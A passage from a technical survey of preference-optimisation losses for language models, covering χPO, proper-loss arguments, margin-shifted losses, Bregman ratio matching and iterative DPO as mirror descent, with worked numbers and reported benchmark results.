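Chi-squared alone cannot produce a DPO-style loss, because it lets the optimal policy give some responses probability zero. Huang and colleagues therefore add KL to it, which gives

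f(t) = ½(t − 1)² + t log t and f′(t) = t + log t.

The KL part keeps every probability positive, and the chi-squared part guards against over-optimisation. The resulting method, χPO, is DPO with log t replaced by t + log t and the margin clipped to within plus or minus twice the largest possible reward. The guarantee is the same for any positive KL weight up to 1.

The extra t makes large increases in probability unnecessary. With β = 0.1 and the rejected response's probability unchanged, χPO reaches a margin of 2.2 when the chosen response is 20 times as probable as under the reference, while DPO needs it to be about 3.5 billion times as probable. Reaching that margin by lowering the rejected response's probability instead takes almost as large a change as in DPO, because log t dominates when t is small. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the ratio t for the optimal policy can grow to about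 1 + R/β under the mixed penalty and about e^(R/β) under KL. With R/β = 10, these limits are 11 and 22,000.

The guarantee compares the policy that χPO learns with any other policy π′. With a suitable β and probability at least 1 − δ, the expected true reward of the learned policy falls short of that of π′ by at most a constant times

V e^(2R) √(C′ log(N/δ)/n).

Here C′ is the coverage coefficient of π′, n the number of comparisons, N the number of policies that the model can represent, and V a limit on the size of the margin. C′ depends on the coverage of π′ alone, whereas the corresponding quantity for DPO is the largest coverage coefficient of any policy in the class, so a few badly covered policies can greatly weaken the guarantee. Huang and colleagues also show that adding an SFT term to DPO does not secure the same guarantee unless the class of policies is convex, which is not true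 of language models. This is a reason not to rely on the SFT term in one-step losses to prevent over-optimisation.

The theorem assumes that judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the responses in the data come from π_ref, and that the model can represent the optimal policy. The best β depends on C′, which nobody knows in advance, and if β is chosen without it, the bound contains C′ instead of √C′. The bound is also weak for long responses, because C′ can be very large. If a policy typically makes each of 200 tokens 10 per cent more probable than the reference does, t is about 190 million, and with 60,000 comparisons the bound exceeds any possible difference in reward. The guarantee is therefore useful only for policies that stay close to the reference over the whole response.

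Later work has built on χPO and found a weakness in it. *SquareχPO* (2025) adapts the method to preference labels that are noisy or have been altered to protect privacy. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) tests χPO on small decision problems, where it did better than DPO in one setting but failed when the data did not come from the reference policy π_ref. The best action appeared often enough in the data for a good estimate of its reward, but it had a low probability under π_ref, so χPO penalised it as if the estimate were unreliable and chose a worse action. The paper's own method, PEPO, still worked. Such a mismatch between the data and π_ref is common because many preference datasets contain responses from models other than the one in training.

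Alfano and colleagues offer no comparable guarantee for their family. On over-optimisation, then, the f-divergences have the stronger theory.

### Proper losses and the next round of training

*DPO Unchained* gives the main argument on the other side, based on proper losses. A forecaster announces a distribution q over possible outcomes, outcome y occurs, and the forecaster pays the loss ℓ_y(q). If the true distribution is p, the expected loss is

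L(p, q) = Σ_y p(y) ℓ_y(q).

The loss is proper if L(p, q) ≥ L(p, p) for all p and q, which means that no forecast q has a lower expected loss than p itself. It is strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher expected loss, as is the case for the logarithmic loss, −log q(y). The regret of forecasting q is the excess expected loss, L(p, q) − L(p, p), which for the logarithmic loss is KL(p, q).

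In preference training, the reference comes from an earlier round, and the policy trained in the present round may become the reference for the next. Let Q(π, π′) be the loss from using π′ as the reference for a policy π. *DPO Unchained* requires that a trained policy be the best starting point for the next round whatever the rewards will be, and expresses this as Q(π, π′) ≥ Q(π, π) for every π′. This is the condition for a proper loss, with the policy as the true distribution and the reference as the forecast. By Theorem 4.1, if the penalty is the regret of a proper loss, it is a Bregman divergence.

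Let h(p) = −L(p, p), and fix a forecast q. The function −L(p, q) is linear in p because L is an average weighted by p. Since L is proper, this function never rises above h, and it meets h at p = q, so it is a tangent to h at q. The regret is the height of h above this tangent, which is by definition the Bregman divergence D_h(p, q).

The argument depends on the cost being linear in the policy, which follows from defining the loss as an average over outcomes, a form the paper adopts from the statistician Leonard Savage. The requirement about the next round does not imply linearity. Any f-divergence is smallest when the reference equals the policy, so Q = D_f also satisfies the stated inequality. For chi-squared, the cost contains π(y|x)²/π′(y|x), and adding a term that depends only on π cannot make this linear in π for every reference.

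There is some reason to want an average, since one can then estimate a reference's loss by sampling responses from the policy and scoring each under the reference, as with the logarithmic loss. But this is a separate assumption, and it contributes more to excluding the f-divergences than the next-round requirement does. *DPO Unchained* acknowledges that f-DPO and χPO fall outside its framework and calls this an open problem. It adds that chi-squared approximates KL to second order, so the two penalties behave alike while the policy stays close to the reference.

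### Are the losses of Alfano and colleagues improper?

The warning that these losses may break properness is based on Theorem 5.1 of *DPO Unchained*. The theorem concerns separable losses, where ℓ_y(q) depends only on q(y). If such a loss is proper for even one true distribution that gives at least three outcomes positive probability, then for those outcomes ℓ_y(q) must equal −K₁ log q(y) + K₂, with K₁ > 0. Versions of this result go back almost seventy years.

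Under squared distance, the term that restores properness cancels between two responses, and the same holds for every potential. This general reply comes from neither paper, but it needs only the tangent argument. Write the mirror map as h(p) = Σ_y H(p(y)), where the derivative of H is φ⁻¹. Since −L(p, q) is the tangent to h at q, the proper loss that belongs to h is

ℓ_y(q) = −φ⁻¹(q(y)) + k(q), where k(q) = Σ_z q(z) φ⁻¹(q(z)) − h(q).

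The term k(q) depends on the whole distribution, so the loss is usually not separable even though the mirror map is. But k(q) is the same for every response, so k(π) and k(π_ref) drop out of the margin. The margin formula in *DPO Unchained* also uses only differences between two responses.

For squared distance, the proper loss is the Brier score with its sign reversed. The table gives the average score of each of three forecasts, with and without the common term, when the true probabilities are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Higher scores are better.

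| Forecast | Average of 2q(y) | Average Brier score, 2q(y) − Σ_z q(z)² |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Without the common term, a forecaster gets the best expected score by putting all the probability on the most likely outcome. The Brier score includes the term, so the honest forecast has the best expected score. Under that forecast, the first outcome still scores 0.4 more than the second, with or without the term.

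The formula for k(q) also shows why the logarithm is special. Each response contributes q φ⁻¹(q) − H(q) to k(q), and the derivative of this term is the gradient weight w(q). With three or more responses, k(q) is constant only if w is constant, which again leaves only the logarithm. With two responses, k(q) is constant whenever w(p) = w(1 − p). For example, the loss (1 − p)² has the weight 2p(1 − p), so it is proper for two outcomes but not for three.

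*DPO Unchained* proposes a repair for separable losses, which leads back to the same place. Take a proper loss for yes-or-no questions, with ℓ_yes(p) as the loss when an event of forecast probability p occurs and ℓ_no(p) when it does not. Then treat each response as such a question and add up the losses:

ℓ_y(q) = ℓ_yes(q(y)) + Σ_z ℓ_no(q(z)), with the sum over all responses z other than y.

The result is proper for any number of responses, and ORPO's mirror map has this form. When two responses are compared, the other terms cancel, and what remains corresponds to the inverse potential φ⁻¹(p) = ℓ_no(p) − ℓ_yes(p). For squared losses, this is p² − (1 − p)² = 2p − 1, which gives the same margin as 2p because the constant cancels. The repair therefore produces the same margins that a separable mirror map gives without it.

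The warning does apply to a loss that scores one response alone, such as the SFT term ψ(π(y_w|x)) in the one-step and temporally aware forms, because no second response cancels the common term. With ψ(p) = 2p, training on this term would push all probability towards the most frequent chosen response to each prompt. By Theorem 5.1, only a logarithmic ψ, the usual choice, makes the policy reproduce the distribution of chosen responses when there are more than two responses.

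## The outer function and Bregman matching of preference ratios

The potential determines the margin u of a comparison, and the outer function g determines how much the loss falls as that margin grows. A designer can change g without changing the penalty on distance from the reference. Bregman Preference Optimization uses a Bregman divergence in this part of the loss, to match preference ratios, whereas the similarly named Mirror Preference Optimization uses one to define that penalty.

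### Preference learning as classification

The classification problem behind reward fitting is to predict which of two responses the judge chose. The prediction is correct when the margin is positive. The error count is a step function of the margin and has no useful slope, so training minimises a substitute that has one, called a surrogate loss. In preference optimisation, the surrogate loss is −g(u).

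Tang and colleagues (2024) built generalized preference optimization (GPO) on this idea. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, describe GPO as a binary classification framework that unifies variants of DPO such as SLiC-HF and IPO.

The choice of g affects the solution as well as the ease of finding it. Suppose judges prefer response A to response B with probability P, and the model can set the margin u between A and B freely. A is the chosen response in a fraction P of the records, where the margin is u, and B is chosen in the rest, where it is −u. For a smooth g, the best margin satisfies

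P g′(u) = (1 − P) g′(−u).

For g = log σ, the solution is the margin log(P/(1 − P)), the log-odds of the judges' preference, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Other outer functions give different margins.

| Outer function g(u) | P = 60% | P = 80% | P = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| log σ(u), as in DPO | 0.41 | 1.39 | 4.60 |
| log σ(u − 1), a shift of γ = 1 | 0.73 | 2.15 | 5.59 |
| −e^(−u), exponential | 0.20 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
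| −max(0, 1 − u), hinge | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −(u − ½)², as in IPO | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.49 |

The hinge gives the same margin to a narrow majority and a nearly unanimous one. IPO's best margin is P − ½, so it never exceeds ½, whereas DPO's grows without limit as P approaches 1. Changing g can therefore change the optimal policy even if the penalty remains KL.

### Choice models and non-convex losses

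The Bradley-Terry model uses the sigmoid to turn a difference in reward into a choice probability. *DPO Unchained* allows any strictly increasing function F instead, and derives this form from assumptions about how people choose. The main assumption is a monotonicity condition. If A beats B at least as clearly as A′ beats B′, and B beats C at least as clearly as B′ beats C′, then A must beat C at least as clearly as A′ beats C′.

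Judges may also decline to choose, so the probabilities of the two choices can add up to less than one. SimPO's constant γ can be interpreted as allowing for these abstentions. With γ = 1 and F(z) = σ(z − 1), a judge who finds two responses equally good picks each with probability 27 per cent and abstains with probability 46 per cent.

The paper's main result, Theorem 4.3, concerns the loss ψ(z), where z = −u. For any strictly increasing functions ψ and F̃, with F̃ between 0 and 1, there is a strictly proper loss for yes-or-no forecasts, with parts ℓ_no and ℓ_yes, such that ψ(z) = ℓ_no(F̃(z)). The choice model gives F̃(z) = 1 − F(−z), which equals F(z) if judges never abstain.

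The proof constructs the proper loss. It sets ℓ_no(p) = ψ(F̃⁻¹(p)) and, where the derivatives exist, gives the other part the slope

ℓ_yes′(p) = −((1 − p)/p) ℓ_no′(p).

If the true probability of "yes" is p and the forecast is q, the expected loss changes with q at the rate ℓ_no′(q)(q − p)/q. This rate is negative when q < p and positive when q > p, so the honest forecast, q = p, minimises the expected loss. The argument does not require ψ to be convex, although nearly all DPO variants use a convex loss.

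However, the theorem's guarantee relies on both parts of a proper loss, and preference training uses only ℓ_no, because every record lists the chosen response first. This makes no difference for symmetric losses such as the logistic, where ℓ_yes(p) = ℓ_no(1 − p). For the exponential loss with Bradley-Terry judges, the construction gives a loss of e^(−u) when A is chosen and u when B is chosen. The average, P e^(−u) + (1 − P)u, is smallest at the log-odds. Ordinary training uses e^u instead of u when B is chosen, and so ends at half the log-odds. This keeps the ranking correct but understates the strength of the preference. If 80 per cent of judges prefer A, the trained margin is 0.69, which corresponds to 67 per cent under the Bradley-Terry model.

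*DPO Unchained* includes a toy test of a non-convex loss, which equals e^(−u) for margins u above log(2/a) and a − (a²/4)e^u below. The loss levels off at a as the margin falls, so pairs that the model ranks very wrongly have little influence on training. The test trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model for 200 steps, each on eight comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-rated responses. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite then compared the model's answers on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark with those of a model trained on the plain exponential loss.

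| a | Win rate against the exponential loss |
|---|---|
| 10 | 44.6% |
| 6 | 54.5% |
| 3 | 53.0% |

These are averages over two runs. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so the choice of prompts alone adds a standard error of about 1.8 points to a single run. The loss with a = 10 is closest to the exponential, yet its result differs most from 50 per cent. The test does not include DPO, and *DPO Unchained* draws no firm conclusions from it.

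### Low loss and correct ranking

Alfano and colleagues show that the best margin has the same sign as the majority preference, assuming that the model can set each margin freely. *Mind the Gap* studies models that cannot do this. It assumes that for every ε > 0, there is some pair of responses, typically near-synonyms, whose rewards no model in the class can separate by more than ε.

Suppose all the data concern one such pair, with ε = 0.01 and unanimous judges. A policy equal to the reference has a margin of zero and a DPO loss of 0.693, while the best available policy has a margin of 0.01 and a loss of 0.688. The losses differ by only 0.005, but the second policy ranks the responses correctly and the first leaves them tied, which counts as an error here. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, a loss close to the best achievable one guarantees nothing about the ranking error.

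This worst case concerns only the excess over the best achievable loss. The loss itself still limits the error, because each misranked pair has a loss of at least log 2. An average DPO loss of 0.07 therefore means that the model misranks at most about 10 per cent of the pairs. *Mind the Gap* also proves an exception. On a finite dataset with unanimous judges, driving the DPO loss to zero removes all ranking errors if the model can rank every pair correctly and scale up its scores.

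One remedy would be to require every model to separate every pair by at least γ. For DPO, the excess ranking error would then be at most the excess loss divided by γ. Neural networks cannot meet this requirement in general. If a small change in the prompt gradually reverses the model's preference between two responses, the margin must pass through zero. *Mind the Gap* therefore shifts the loss instead of restricting the model, replacing g(u) with g(u − γ). With ℓ(u) = −g(u), and leaving aside correction terms for restricted model classes, the resulting bound is

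excess ranking error ≤ (excess shifted loss)/ℓ(−γ) + A_γ.

For the logistic loss, the factor 1/ℓ(−γ) falls from 1.44 at γ = 0 to 0.76 at γ = 1. The additional term A_γ, the approximation gap, measures how far the model falls short of the required margin. If no margin can exceed some K < γ, the gap is at least ℓ(K − γ)/ℓ(−γ), even when perfect ranking is possible.

For the near-synonyms above, K is 0.01, and with γ = 1 the gap is 0.994, so the bound still allows an error of 99.4 per cent on the pair that motivated the shift. *Mind the Gap* concludes that a margin is necessary and sufficient for consistency, but the shifted loss gives a useful guarantee only where the model can at least nearly reach the required margin.

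Steeper losses have a smaller gap. For the polynomial hinge max(0, 1 − u)^k, the ratio is (1 − K/(1 + γ))^k. With K = 2 and γ = 3, the ratio is 0.5 for the ordinary hinge, 0.25 for its square and 0.125 for its cube. In an experiment on Anthropic's dialogue data with γ = 1, accuracy was 71.6 per cent with the logistic loss, 94.5 per cent with IPO's squared loss and 99.7 per cent with the cubic hinge. These figures probably measure the fit to training pairs, because Wang and colleagues' DPO model reached only 67.2 per cent on the same kind of data.

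For a loss that levels off, the ratio tends to 1 as γ grows. The non-convex loss in *DPO Unchained* is of this type, so by this measure it gives a weak guarantee. Such losses can still be useful when some labels are wrong, because a mislabelled pair can do only limited harm.

*Mind the Gap* also proposes structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO), which makes the shift proportional to the difference in meaning between the two responses. SA-DPO ranked more test pairs correctly than DPO or SimPO did on UltraFeedback with a Llama-3-8B model.

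| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissimilar responses | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| Similar responses | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| Hardest similar responses | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |

It is less clear whether SA-DPO works by its intended mechanism. In a separate test on 100 nearly identical pairs, it was supposed to relax the separation, but its margin was larger than DPO's, at about 6.3 compared with 1.7. DPO has no shift, so adding a positive one can only increase the separation required. The improvement over SimPO, which uses the same shift for every pair, fits the theory better.

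The bound does not depend on how the margin is computed, so *Mind the Gap* extends it to objectives with any Bregman penalty. The potential still matters because it can limit K. Under squared distance with a uniform reference, the margin cannot exceed 2β, whereas a 0-potential sets no such limit. With β = 0.1 and γ = 1, the squared-distance limit makes the approximation gap at least 0.89.

Another theorem in *Mind the Gap* states that the ranking loss and the Bregman-penalised objective have the same optimal policy if judges choose with probability e^(−ℓ(z)), where z is the difference in reward. For the logistic loss, this is the Bradley-Terry model. For most other losses, the two choice probabilities do not add up to one. For example, they would be 1 and 0.37 for the squared loss (z − ½)² at z = ½. The equivalence therefore does not extend to an arbitrary g.

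### Matching the data's preference ratio

Bregman Preference Optimization (BPO), the method of Kim and colleagues, chooses g in a way that preserves DPO's solution. It starts from the ratio

R_data = P(y_l preferred to y_w) / P(y_w preferred to y_l),

which is ¼ if 80 per cent of judges prefer the chosen response. The model's counterpart is

R = [π(y_l|x) π_ref(y_w|x) / (π(y_w|x) π_ref(y_l|x))]^β.

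The ratio R is e^(−u), where u is the DPO margin. If R equals R_data for every pair, the margins equal the judges' log-odds and the policy is DPO's optimal policy. The ratios between response probabilities determine a policy completely, so matching them requires neither a reward model nor a normalising constant.

To measure the mismatch, Kim and colleagues use a Bregman divergence between two positive numbers. Let b be a strictly convex function of one number, which is unrelated to the mirror map h. The quantity to minimise is the average over the data of

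b(R_data) − b(R) − b′(R)(R_data − R).

R_data is unknown, because a dataset contains individual judgements rather than probabilities. But it can be eliminated. A record with A chosen over B occurs with probability P, and R_data for that record is (1 − P)/P. Their product is 1 − P, the probability of the reverse record, for which the model's ratio is 1/R. The average of R_data b′(R) therefore equals the average of b′(1/R), and the loss becomes, up to a constant,

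L_b = E[ b′(R)R − b(R) − b′(1/R) ].

Several choices of b come from established methods for estimating probability ratios: the Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP), least-squares importance fitting (LSIF) and Basu's power divergence. Substituting R = e^(−u) gives each loss as a function of the margin.

| Instance | b(R) | Loss, up to a constant | g′(u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (DPO) | ½[R log R − (1 + R) log(1 + R)] | log(1 + e^(−u)) | 1/(1 + e^u) |
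| KLIEP | R log R − R | e^(−u) − u | 1 + e^(−u) |
| LSIF | (R − 1)² | e^(−2u) − 2e^u | 2e^u + 2e^(−2u) |
| Basu's power | (R^(1+λ) − R)/λ | e^(−(1+λ)u) − ((1+λ)/λ)e^(λu) | (1+λ)(e^(λu) + e^(−(1+λ)u)) |

All these losses depend on the policy only through the DPO margin. The inverse potential is still the logarithm and the penalty is still KL, so the function b changes only g. The KL divergence in KLIEP's name refers to the estimation of ratios, not to the penalty.

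Kim and colleagues prove that, with a sufficiently flexible model, every b leads to the same optimal policy. The formula for the best margin shows why. Differentiating L_b gives

g′(u) = R² b″(R) + b″(1/R)/R,

and replacing u with −u multiplies this by e^u. The condition P g′(u) = (1 − P) g′(−u) then reduces to e^u = P/(1 − P), whatever b is. Conversely, any smooth, strictly increasing g with g′(−u) = e^u g′(u) comes from some b. The BPO losses are thus exactly the smooth outer functions whose best margin is always the log-odds.

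When P = 80 per cent, the best margin is 1.39. At that margin, the records with A chosen together push it up with a strength of 0.16 under DPO, 1 under KLIEP and 6.5 under LSIF. Under each loss, the records with B chosen push it down with equal strength.

The KLIEP loss also corrects the exponential loss, because its best margin is the full log-odds. The proper loss constructed above equals e^(−u) when the first response of a pair is chosen and u when the second is. Applying it to each record in both orders and adding the results gives the KLIEP loss, e^(−u) − u.

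### Scaling the updates

At the start of training, when u = 0, the LSIF gradient is eight times as large as DPO's. Such differences can upset a learning rate tuned for DPO. Kim and colleagues therefore propose the scaled Basu's power divergence (SBA), which divides b by s(1 + λ):

b(R) = (R^(1+λ) − R)/(sλ(1 + λ)), so that g′(u) = (e^(λu) + e^(−(1+λ)u))/s.

With s = 4, the initial gradient is the same as DPO's for every λ. The values of g′(u) then differ as follows.

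| Margin u | DPO | SBA, λ = −0.5 | SBA, λ → 0 | SBA, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 1.36 | 2.10 | 13.7 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 1.85 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 13.6 |

At λ = −0.5 the loss is e^(−u/2), and training behaves much as it does under DPO. A positive λ makes the updates grow again once a pair has a large margin. Kim and colleagues describe this as prioritising confident examples, and they found that larger values of λ spread the margins more widely. Unlike the gradient weight, g′(u) does not change the balance between the two responses.

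The theorem about a common optimum assumes that the data include both possible judgements of each pair, but in practice a dataset often contains only one. No opposite judgement then limits the margin, and for λ ≥ 0 the loss falls without bound as the margin grows. DPO's margins also grow in this case, but its updates get steadily weaker. With a positive λ, the updates eventually grow exponentially, so the result depends more on the learning rate, on when training stops and on how other examples constrain the shared network.

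### Experiments with ratio matching

Kim and colleagues compared the losses on Anthropic's dialogue data with Pythia 2.8B, using the same fine-tuned starting model and hyperparameters for each. GPT-4 judged the answers against the dataset's preferred responses. The table also includes f-DPO and f-PO. The f-PO loss measures an f-divergence between the policy and DPO's optimal policy. Its exact form needs a learned reward model, but the comparison used a simpler pairwise approximation.

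| Loss | Win rate against preferred responses (%) | Entropy | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 48.5 | 2.801 | 0.145 |
| f-DPO, forward KL | 34.5 | 3.354 | 0.088 |
| f-DPO, chi-squared | 53.5 | 2.369 | 0.134 |
| f-PO, Jensen-Shannon | 54.5 | 2.531 | 0.154 |
| BPO, KLIEP | 48.5 | 2.901 | 0.151 |
| BPO, LSIF | 50.5 | 2.908 | 0.139 |
| BPO, Basu's power | 51.0 | 2.803 | 0.141 |
| BPO, SBA | 57.0 | 3.010 | 0.132 |

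SBA had the highest win rate and was more diverse than DPO by both measures. The f-DPO and f-PO losses with higher win rates than DPO all had lower entropy. The other BPO instances were close to DPO. All the win rates are multiples of half a point, which would fit a test of 200 prompts. If so, each has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and only SBA's lead over DPO is large enough to be of much interest.

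SBA and the unscaled power divergence differ only by a constant factor for the same λ. If both runs used the same λ, their six-point difference comes from the size of the updates, not from the divergence. Tuning the learning rate separately for each loss would show how much the shape of g contributes.

When GPT-J summarised Reddit posts, its win rate against the preferred summaries was 61.0 per cent with SBA, 52.5 with f-PO and 47.0 with DPO. SBA again had the highest entropy. Gains were smaller for larger models. On AlpacaEval 2, adding BPO to DPO raised Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers, from 15.1 to 19.1 per cent. Adding BPO to SimPO raised it from 21.5 to 23.7 per cent.

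The best score, 55.9 per cent with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, also came from adding BPO to SimPO. SimPO alone scored 53.7 per cent and DPO scored 48.2 per cent, so most of the difference between BPO and DPO comes from SimPO's margin, which averages over length and uses no reference model. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts, adding BPO raised SimPO's win rate from 36.5 to 38.0 per cent.

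Later methods extend ratio matching to other settings: DDRO (2025) to unpaired data, TokenRatio (2026) to individual tokens and BSO (2026) to safety alignment.

### Two places for a Bregman divergence

One loss can use both the penalty's divergence, which compares two policies, and BPO's divergence, which compares two ratios for a pair of responses. Any potential gives a margin u, the model's ratio is e^(−u), and any b can be used to match that ratio to the data. Kim and colleagues tried the corresponding combination with f-DPO margins. Replacing the logistic loss with SBA raised the win rate from 34.5 to 39.5 per cent for forward KL and from 52.0 to 55.0 per cent for Jensen-Shannon.

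Changing the penalty's divergence changes the optimal policy, as in the earlier example with three responses. Kim and colleagues count this as a disadvantage of f-DPO, but it is a disadvantage only if the developer wants the KL-optimal policy.

Changing the matching divergence does not change the optimal policy, only the path of training and the errors of a model that cannot reach the optimum. Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, which gives one pair a margin of θ and another a margin of 2θ, and 90 per cent of judges agree on each pair. Both margins should be 2.20, which this model cannot produce. DPO gives margins of 1.43 and 2.87, while LSIF gives 1.15 and 2.30. LSIF therefore fits the pair with the larger margin more closely than DPO does, and the other pair less closely.

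## Repeating the step with a moving reference policy

A single run of preference training approximates one mirror-descent step from the reference policy. Mirror descent normally takes many steps, each starting where the last one ended. Repeating the step in preference training means using the policy from one round as the reference for the next, usually with new responses sampled from that policy.

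### How steps add up

Suppose that the reward stays fixed and that every round finds the exact optimum for a 0-potential. The optimality condition then links the policies before and after a round:

φ⁻¹(π_new(y|x)) = φ⁻¹(π_old(y|x)) + (r(x, y) − λ)/β.

In the mirrored space, each round adds the same multiple of the reward, apart from a constant λ that may differ between rounds. After T rounds from a starting policy π_0, the total change is

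φ⁻¹(π_T(y|x)) − φ⁻¹(π_0(y|x)) = (r(x, y) − average λ)/(β/T).

This is the optimality condition for one round from π_0 at penalty strength β/T. That round has only one optimum, so T rounds at β end at the same policy as one round at β/T. For KL, *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, by Huang and colleagues, gives this policy as π_T ∝ π_0 exp(Tr/β). In the earlier example with three responses and β = 1, a second KL round moves the policy from (0.784, 0.173, 0.042) to (0.919, 0.075, 0.007). One round from the original reference at β = 0.5 gives the same policy.

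If the reward changes between rounds, the same sum holds with the average reward in place of r. Squared distance lacks this property because projection discards information. For example, with two initially equally likely responses, β = 1, and rewards of (3, 0) then (0, 1), the first round moves the policy to (1, 0) and the second moves it to (0.75, 0.25). A single round at β = 0.5 with the average rewards, (1.5, 0.5), ends at (1, 0) instead.

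Steps with an f-divergence generally do not combine into a single step with a weaker penalty either. For example, under the mixed penalty of χPO with β = 0.1, two rounds raise the probability of a response with reward 1 from 0.01 to 0.65 when the only alternative has reward 0. One round with β = 0.05 raises it only to 0.18. Under this penalty, moving the reference therefore produces a different policy from lowering β, whereas under KL the two have the same effect.

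Margins also add up if developers repeat DPO on the same comparisons. When 80 per cent of judges prefer one response, the loss in each round is lowest at a margin of 1.39 relative to that round's reference. After five rounds, the margin relative to π_0 is 6.9, equivalent to a 99.9 per cent preference. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) rejects DPO as an update for interacting agents because DPO's loss always falls as the margin grows, so the margin never settles. Within a single round, this is true only if the judges are unanimous. If they are divided, each round has a finite optimum, but the total margin still grows from round to round.

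### How many rounds are needed

Let π_max be the policy with the highest expected reward when there is no penalty. A bound on the remaining gap follows from the three-point identity, which holds for any three distributions p, q and s:

D_h(p, s) = D_h(p, q) + D_h(q, s) + ⟨∇h(q) − ∇h(s), p − q⟩.

To check it, write out the three divergences and cancel the values of h. Now set p = π_max, q = π_new and s = π_old. By the optimality condition, ∇h(π_new) − ∇h(π_old) equals r/β minus a constant, and the constant drops out because both policies sum to one. Rearranging gives

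⟨r, π_max − π_new⟩ = β[D_h(π_max, π_old) − D_h(π_max, π_new) − D_h(π_new, π_old)].

The left side is the reward gap after the round. Adding up T rounds cancels all the intermediate distances to π_max, and the terms left over with a minus sign can only lower the total. The T gaps therefore sum to at most β D_h(π_max, π_0). No round lowers the expected reward, since keeping the old policy is always possible and costs nothing, so the last gap is the smallest and

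reward gap after T rounds ≤ β D_h(π_max, π_0)/T.

If the mirror map allows zero probabilities, the non-negativity multipliers turn the equality above into an inequality in the direction the proof requires, so the bound still holds.

With KL, D_h(π_max, π_0) is −log of the best response's probability under π_0. If that probability is 0.01, the divergence is 4.6, so with β = 1, 47 rounds guarantee a gap below 0.1. If the probability is 10⁻⁵⁰, the divergence is 115, only 25 times as large. The bound is often loose. For example, with β = 1 and an initial probability of 0.01, if the best response has reward 1 and all others have reward 0, the gap after ten rounds is 0.0045, while the bound is 0.46.

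The table compares three potentials, again with β = 1, when π_0 spreads its probability evenly over 100 responses. One response has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0.

| φ⁻¹(p) | D_h(π_max, π_0) | Probability of the best response after one round |
|---|---|---|
| log p (KL) | 4.6 | 0.027 |
| 2p (squared distance) | 0.99 | 0.505 |
| −2/√p | 36 | 0.011 |

With n equally likely responses, the three distances are log n, 1 − 1/n and 4(√n − 1). Squared distance has the smallest bound because it barely limits how far the policy moves, so the policy reaches even odds in a single round. The bound counts rounds that are solved exactly, so it does not measure how hard it is to approximate a large step with a neural network.

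### Algorithms that approximate the step

In each round, iterative DPO samples pairs of responses from the current policy, has a judge compare them, and runs DPO with the current policy as the reference. Online DPO also samples from the current policy but keeps the original reference in the loss. It still has the same solution as the fixed-reference objective, as Huang and colleagues point out for a squared-loss version with observed rewards, so its fresh samples do not add mirror-descent steps.

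SPIN, a relative of iterative DPO, does without a judge by taking the chosen response from a fine-tuning dataset and the rejected one from the previous policy. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes both methods as alternating between fitting a reward that separates the better responses from the worse and taking a KL step towards that reward. The framework also contains a Bregman divergence, but it limits how much the reward changes between rounds. The distance between successive policies is still KL.

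Where numerical rewards are available, a method can fit the step directly. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, do this by minimising

(β log(π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) − β log(π(y′|x)/π_t(y′|x)) − [r(x, y) − r(x, y′)])²

over pairs of responses y and y′, where π_t is the policy at the start of the round. The first response comes from π_t and the other from π_t or a fixed dataset. The loss is the squared difference between the margin and the true reward gap. IPO's loss has the same shape but a fixed target.

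If the loss reaches zero for all pairs, the new policy is the exact KL step, because two reward functions that give the same differences between responses can differ only by a constant for each prompt. The same argument holds for any 0-potential, with differences in φ⁻¹ in place of the log-ratios, though for most potentials the numbers would again overflow or vanish on whole responses. Gao and colleagues also show that solving the regression approximately, with one iteration of a standard least-squares procedure, gives the natural policy gradient, an older reinforcement learning method.

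REBEL outperformed PPO and DPO at summarisation with models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Unlike PPO, it needs no separate network to predict rewards during training. The comparison with DPO does not isolate the effect of the moving reference, because REBEL also uses numerical rewards and fresh samples.

### An approximation that changes the penalty

Regression on single responses is possible too, but then the normalising constant no longer cancels. For KL, the exact target is

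β log(π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) = r(x, y) − b(x), where b(x) = β log E[exp(r(x, y)/β)],

with the expectation over responses from π_t. When β is small, a few high-reward samples dominate this average, so estimates from limited samples are unstable. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, study a shortcut that replaces b(x) with the mean reward. They report that its developers used it to train the language models Kimi K1.5 and K2.

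The mean reward never exceeds b(x), so the targets are generally too high to belong to a probability distribution, and the regression has to compromise. Xu and colleagues prove that the compromise is the exact optimum for a different penalty,

β KL(π, π_t) + (ν/(2β)) Σ_y π_t(y|x)(π(y|x)/π_t(y|x) − 1)².

The added term is a chi-squared divergence, as in χPO, and its weight adjusts automatically through ν. For rewards of 0 or 1 and a success rate s, the weight ν/(2β) tends to s(1 − s)/2 as β goes to zero, so the shortcut still restrains the policy when the nominal KL penalty is negligible.

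The effect is large when success is rare. For β = 0.1 and a success rate of 0.10, solving their equations gives a new success rate of 0.75, while the exact KL step gives 0.9996. Starting from a success rate of 0.50, the new rates are 0.997 and 0.99995, respectively. In their experiments on mathematical reasoning, the shortcut was more stable and performed better than GRPO, a common method that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt.

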